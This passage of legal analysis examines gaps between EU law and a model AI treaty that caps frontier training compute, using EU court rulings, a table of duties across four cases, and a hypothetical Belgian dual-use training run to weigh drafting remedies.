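Suppose better training methods have made models dangerous at a tenth of the computing power an AI treaty permits. Finland wants the treaty's members to lower the threshold, but the Council's working group wants to wait for more evidence. Under the PFOS ruling, Finland could break EU law just by submitting its proposal. Finland could say its proposal covered only armed forces, which are its own responsibility, but the model treaty sets one threshold for armies and companies alike.

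The UN Food and Agriculture Organization has a partial remedy. Before each meeting, the EU and its members must tell the other countries which of them is competent on each agenda item and who will vote. This prevents surprises, but it takes a lot of preparation and doesn't settle the common position. The Council could also let a member state submit a safety proposal if the EU has taken no position within, say, 30 days, but the EU would then sometimes look divided in front of the United States and China.

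### Taking a fellow member to an outside tribunal

Member states can take disputes with each other to the wrong forum. In 2001 Ireland began arbitration against the United Kingdom, then an EU member, under the law-of-the-sea convention, to which both countries and the EU belonged. Ireland feared that the MOX plant at Sellafield, which made nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium, would pollute the Irish Sea.

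The Commission then sued Ireland. The CJEU held in 2006 that much of the dispute concerned parts of the convention that had become EU law, and that only the CJEU could settle disputes between member states about EU law. Ireland had argued that arbitration had practical advantages, including quick interim orders, but the judges replied that they could issue interim orders too. They also held that Ireland should have informed and consulted the EU institutions before starting the arbitration. Ireland withdrew its claim the following year.

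Part of Ireland's complaint concerned the risk of terrorism. The judges did not decide whether EU law covered that part, but said it was their job to identify any elements outside their jurisdiction. This could cause a problem in Case C, where a company trains one model for both the army and commercial customers. If Estonia complained about such a run in Latvia, it would have to take the commercial part to the Court of Justice and might be able to take the military part to the treaty's own tribunal, but it could be unsure how to separate the two.

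The law-of-the-sea convention gives priority to other binding procedures that the countries in a dispute have already accepted. An AI treaty could include the same rule, which would protect the Court's role and make clear to member states where to take their disputes. Countries outside Europe might object that Europeans were judging one another in private. The rule should therefore leave those countries free to bring their own claims before the treaty's tribunal.

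### Four duties, four cases

A gap opens when the party with the power, whether the EU or a member state, has not accepted the duty to act under the international treaty. Strictly speaking, one of them always has the power, because any power that the EU treaties do not give to the EU stays with the member states.

The table covers a case in which the EU has joined the model treaty and passed a regulation under Article 114, but the member state hosting the training run has not ratified the treaty. The regulation bans frontier training by companies, requires them to declare large clusters and lets the Commission inspect and fine them. Like the AI Act, it excludes purely military activity. Each cell shows who would be legally bound to carry out the duty.

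| Duty | Case A: model for sale | Case B: in-house model | Case C: army and customers | Case D: defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | EU | EU | EU | Nobody |
| Declaration and inspection | Both | Both | Both, but perhaps nobody for classified areas | Nobody |
| Penalties | Both | Both | Both | Nobody |
| Armed forces | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Both the EU and the member state would have duties here even though the state has not ratified the treaty, because the state's duties come from EU law. National authorities would have to help the Commission's inspectors enter a data centre, and national courts would have to impose effective penalties alongside the Commission's fines.

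"Nobody" has a different explanation in different parts of the table:

- **Armed forces, Cases A and B.** No army takes part, so there is nothing to enforce. These two cells are harmless.
- **Armed forces, Case C.** The regulation binds the company but not the army that ordered the model. The state has made no promise on the army's behalf.
- **All of Case D.** The regulation excludes the ministry's run, and the state has not accepted the treaty's ban, its inspectors or its duty to punish offenders.
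- **Classified areas, Case C.** The state may be able to keep inspectors out under Article 346 TFEU, and it owes the treaty's other members no access of its own.

If the state ratified the treaty, "member state" would replace "nobody" throughout Cases C and D. Article 114 provides a weaker basis for banning purely in-house training. If the Court annulled that part of the regulation, the first three cells for Case B could also become "nobody".

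### A dual-use run in a state that has not ratified

Suppose Belgium has signed the treaty but cannot ratify it because one of its regional parliaments has not approved it. The EU and the other 26 member states have joined. A Belgian company starts a month-long training run above the limit, for a model it has promised to the Belgian army and several banks.

At the start, the EU's regulation fairly clearly applies because the run is not purely military, and the Commission orders the company to stop. On the tenth day, the company cancels its contracts with the banks and says it is now working only for the army. The defence ministry confirms this in a letter.

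The Commission can reply that the run was commercial when it began, and that a general-purpose model does not become military because its customers have changed. Both are good arguments, but it is unsettled whether EU law can apply to a company that trains models solely for an army. The Court might need more than the remaining 20 days to give even a provisional ruling on this.

Meanwhile Canada, which has also joined the treaty, asks to inspect the data centre. The EU replies that its declaration of competence leaves armed forces to the member states. Belgium replies that it is not a party. Under the general law of treaties, a country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Hosting a banned run arguably breaks this rule. But Canada can't bring the claim before the treaty's tribunal,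 because Belgium has not accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction.

The other member states can't use that tribunal against Belgium either. They could complain to the Court of Justice, relying on the Étang de Berre ruling and the duty of sincere cooperation, but Belgium would answer that the military part of the treaty lies outside EU law. Infringement proceedings would in any case take far too long.

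The training run finishes and the army receives its model. Six months later, the company offers a version to banks. EU law clearly applies again at that point, provided that lawmakers have banned the sale of models from military runs. The Commission can then keep the model off the market, but the treaty was meant to stop anyone from training it.

Relabelling the run as military helped the company because responsibility for military runs lay with Belgium, which had not ratified the treaty. If Belgium had ratified, the run would have breached the treaty under either label, and Canada could have held the Belgian government to account.

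### Drafting remedies and their costs

A membership clause could prevent the Belgian problem by delaying the EU's membership until all 27 member states had ratified. The law-of-the-sea convention has a weaker version, which let the EU join once a majority of its members had done so. The EU joined in 1998, but Denmark did not ratify until 2004. But requiring all 27 to ratify first would give every national parliament, and some regional ones, a veto over the EU's membership. After CETA, the treaty's other parties might not want to wait for every member state to ratify.

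A milder clause could let the EU join early but allow other parties to stop supplying AI chips to any member state that had not ratified. This would put pressure on that state's government without delaying everyone else. But it would be hard to enforce. If Germany had ratified and Belgium had not, a company could buy chips in Germany and move them to Belgium within the single market. The other parties could stop this only by restricting sales to the whole EU, which would punish the states that had ratified.

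Drafters could instead place the duty covering military training runs directly on each state, preferably in a separate protocol. Each of the 27 member states has already accepted the ban on chemical weapons in its own name. The protocol could take effect among willing states without delaying the rules for companies. But a government with a military AI programme could sign the main treaty, take credit for it and never join the protocol.

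The treaty and the EU's regulation could also classify training runs by who operates the cluster rather than who ordered the model. Any run on a company's cluster would count as civilian, even if an army was the only customer. The Belgian company would then gain nothing by cancelling its contracts. But civilian inspectors would see work for the armed forces, and a government could challenge the EU's rule under the national-security clause. The rule would also need to cover leased and borrowed equipment, or a ministry could avoid it by taking over the cluster for a month.

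Joint liability would help countries outside Europe most. Canada, for example, could claim against the EU or any participating member state without first working out how powers are divided between them. An outside tribunal would not have to interpret that division either, which would avoid an objection the Court of Justice has raised to other treaties. But Germany might have to pay for a Spanish breach, and the EU might be liable for a breach by a member state's army, which it has no power to command.

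Joint liability also can't bind a state that hasn't joined the treaty. In the Belgian example, the EU and the other 26 governments would be responsible for a training run that none of them could stop. They would probably refuse joint liability for military runs unless the treaty also required every member state to ratify, which would bring back the national veto.
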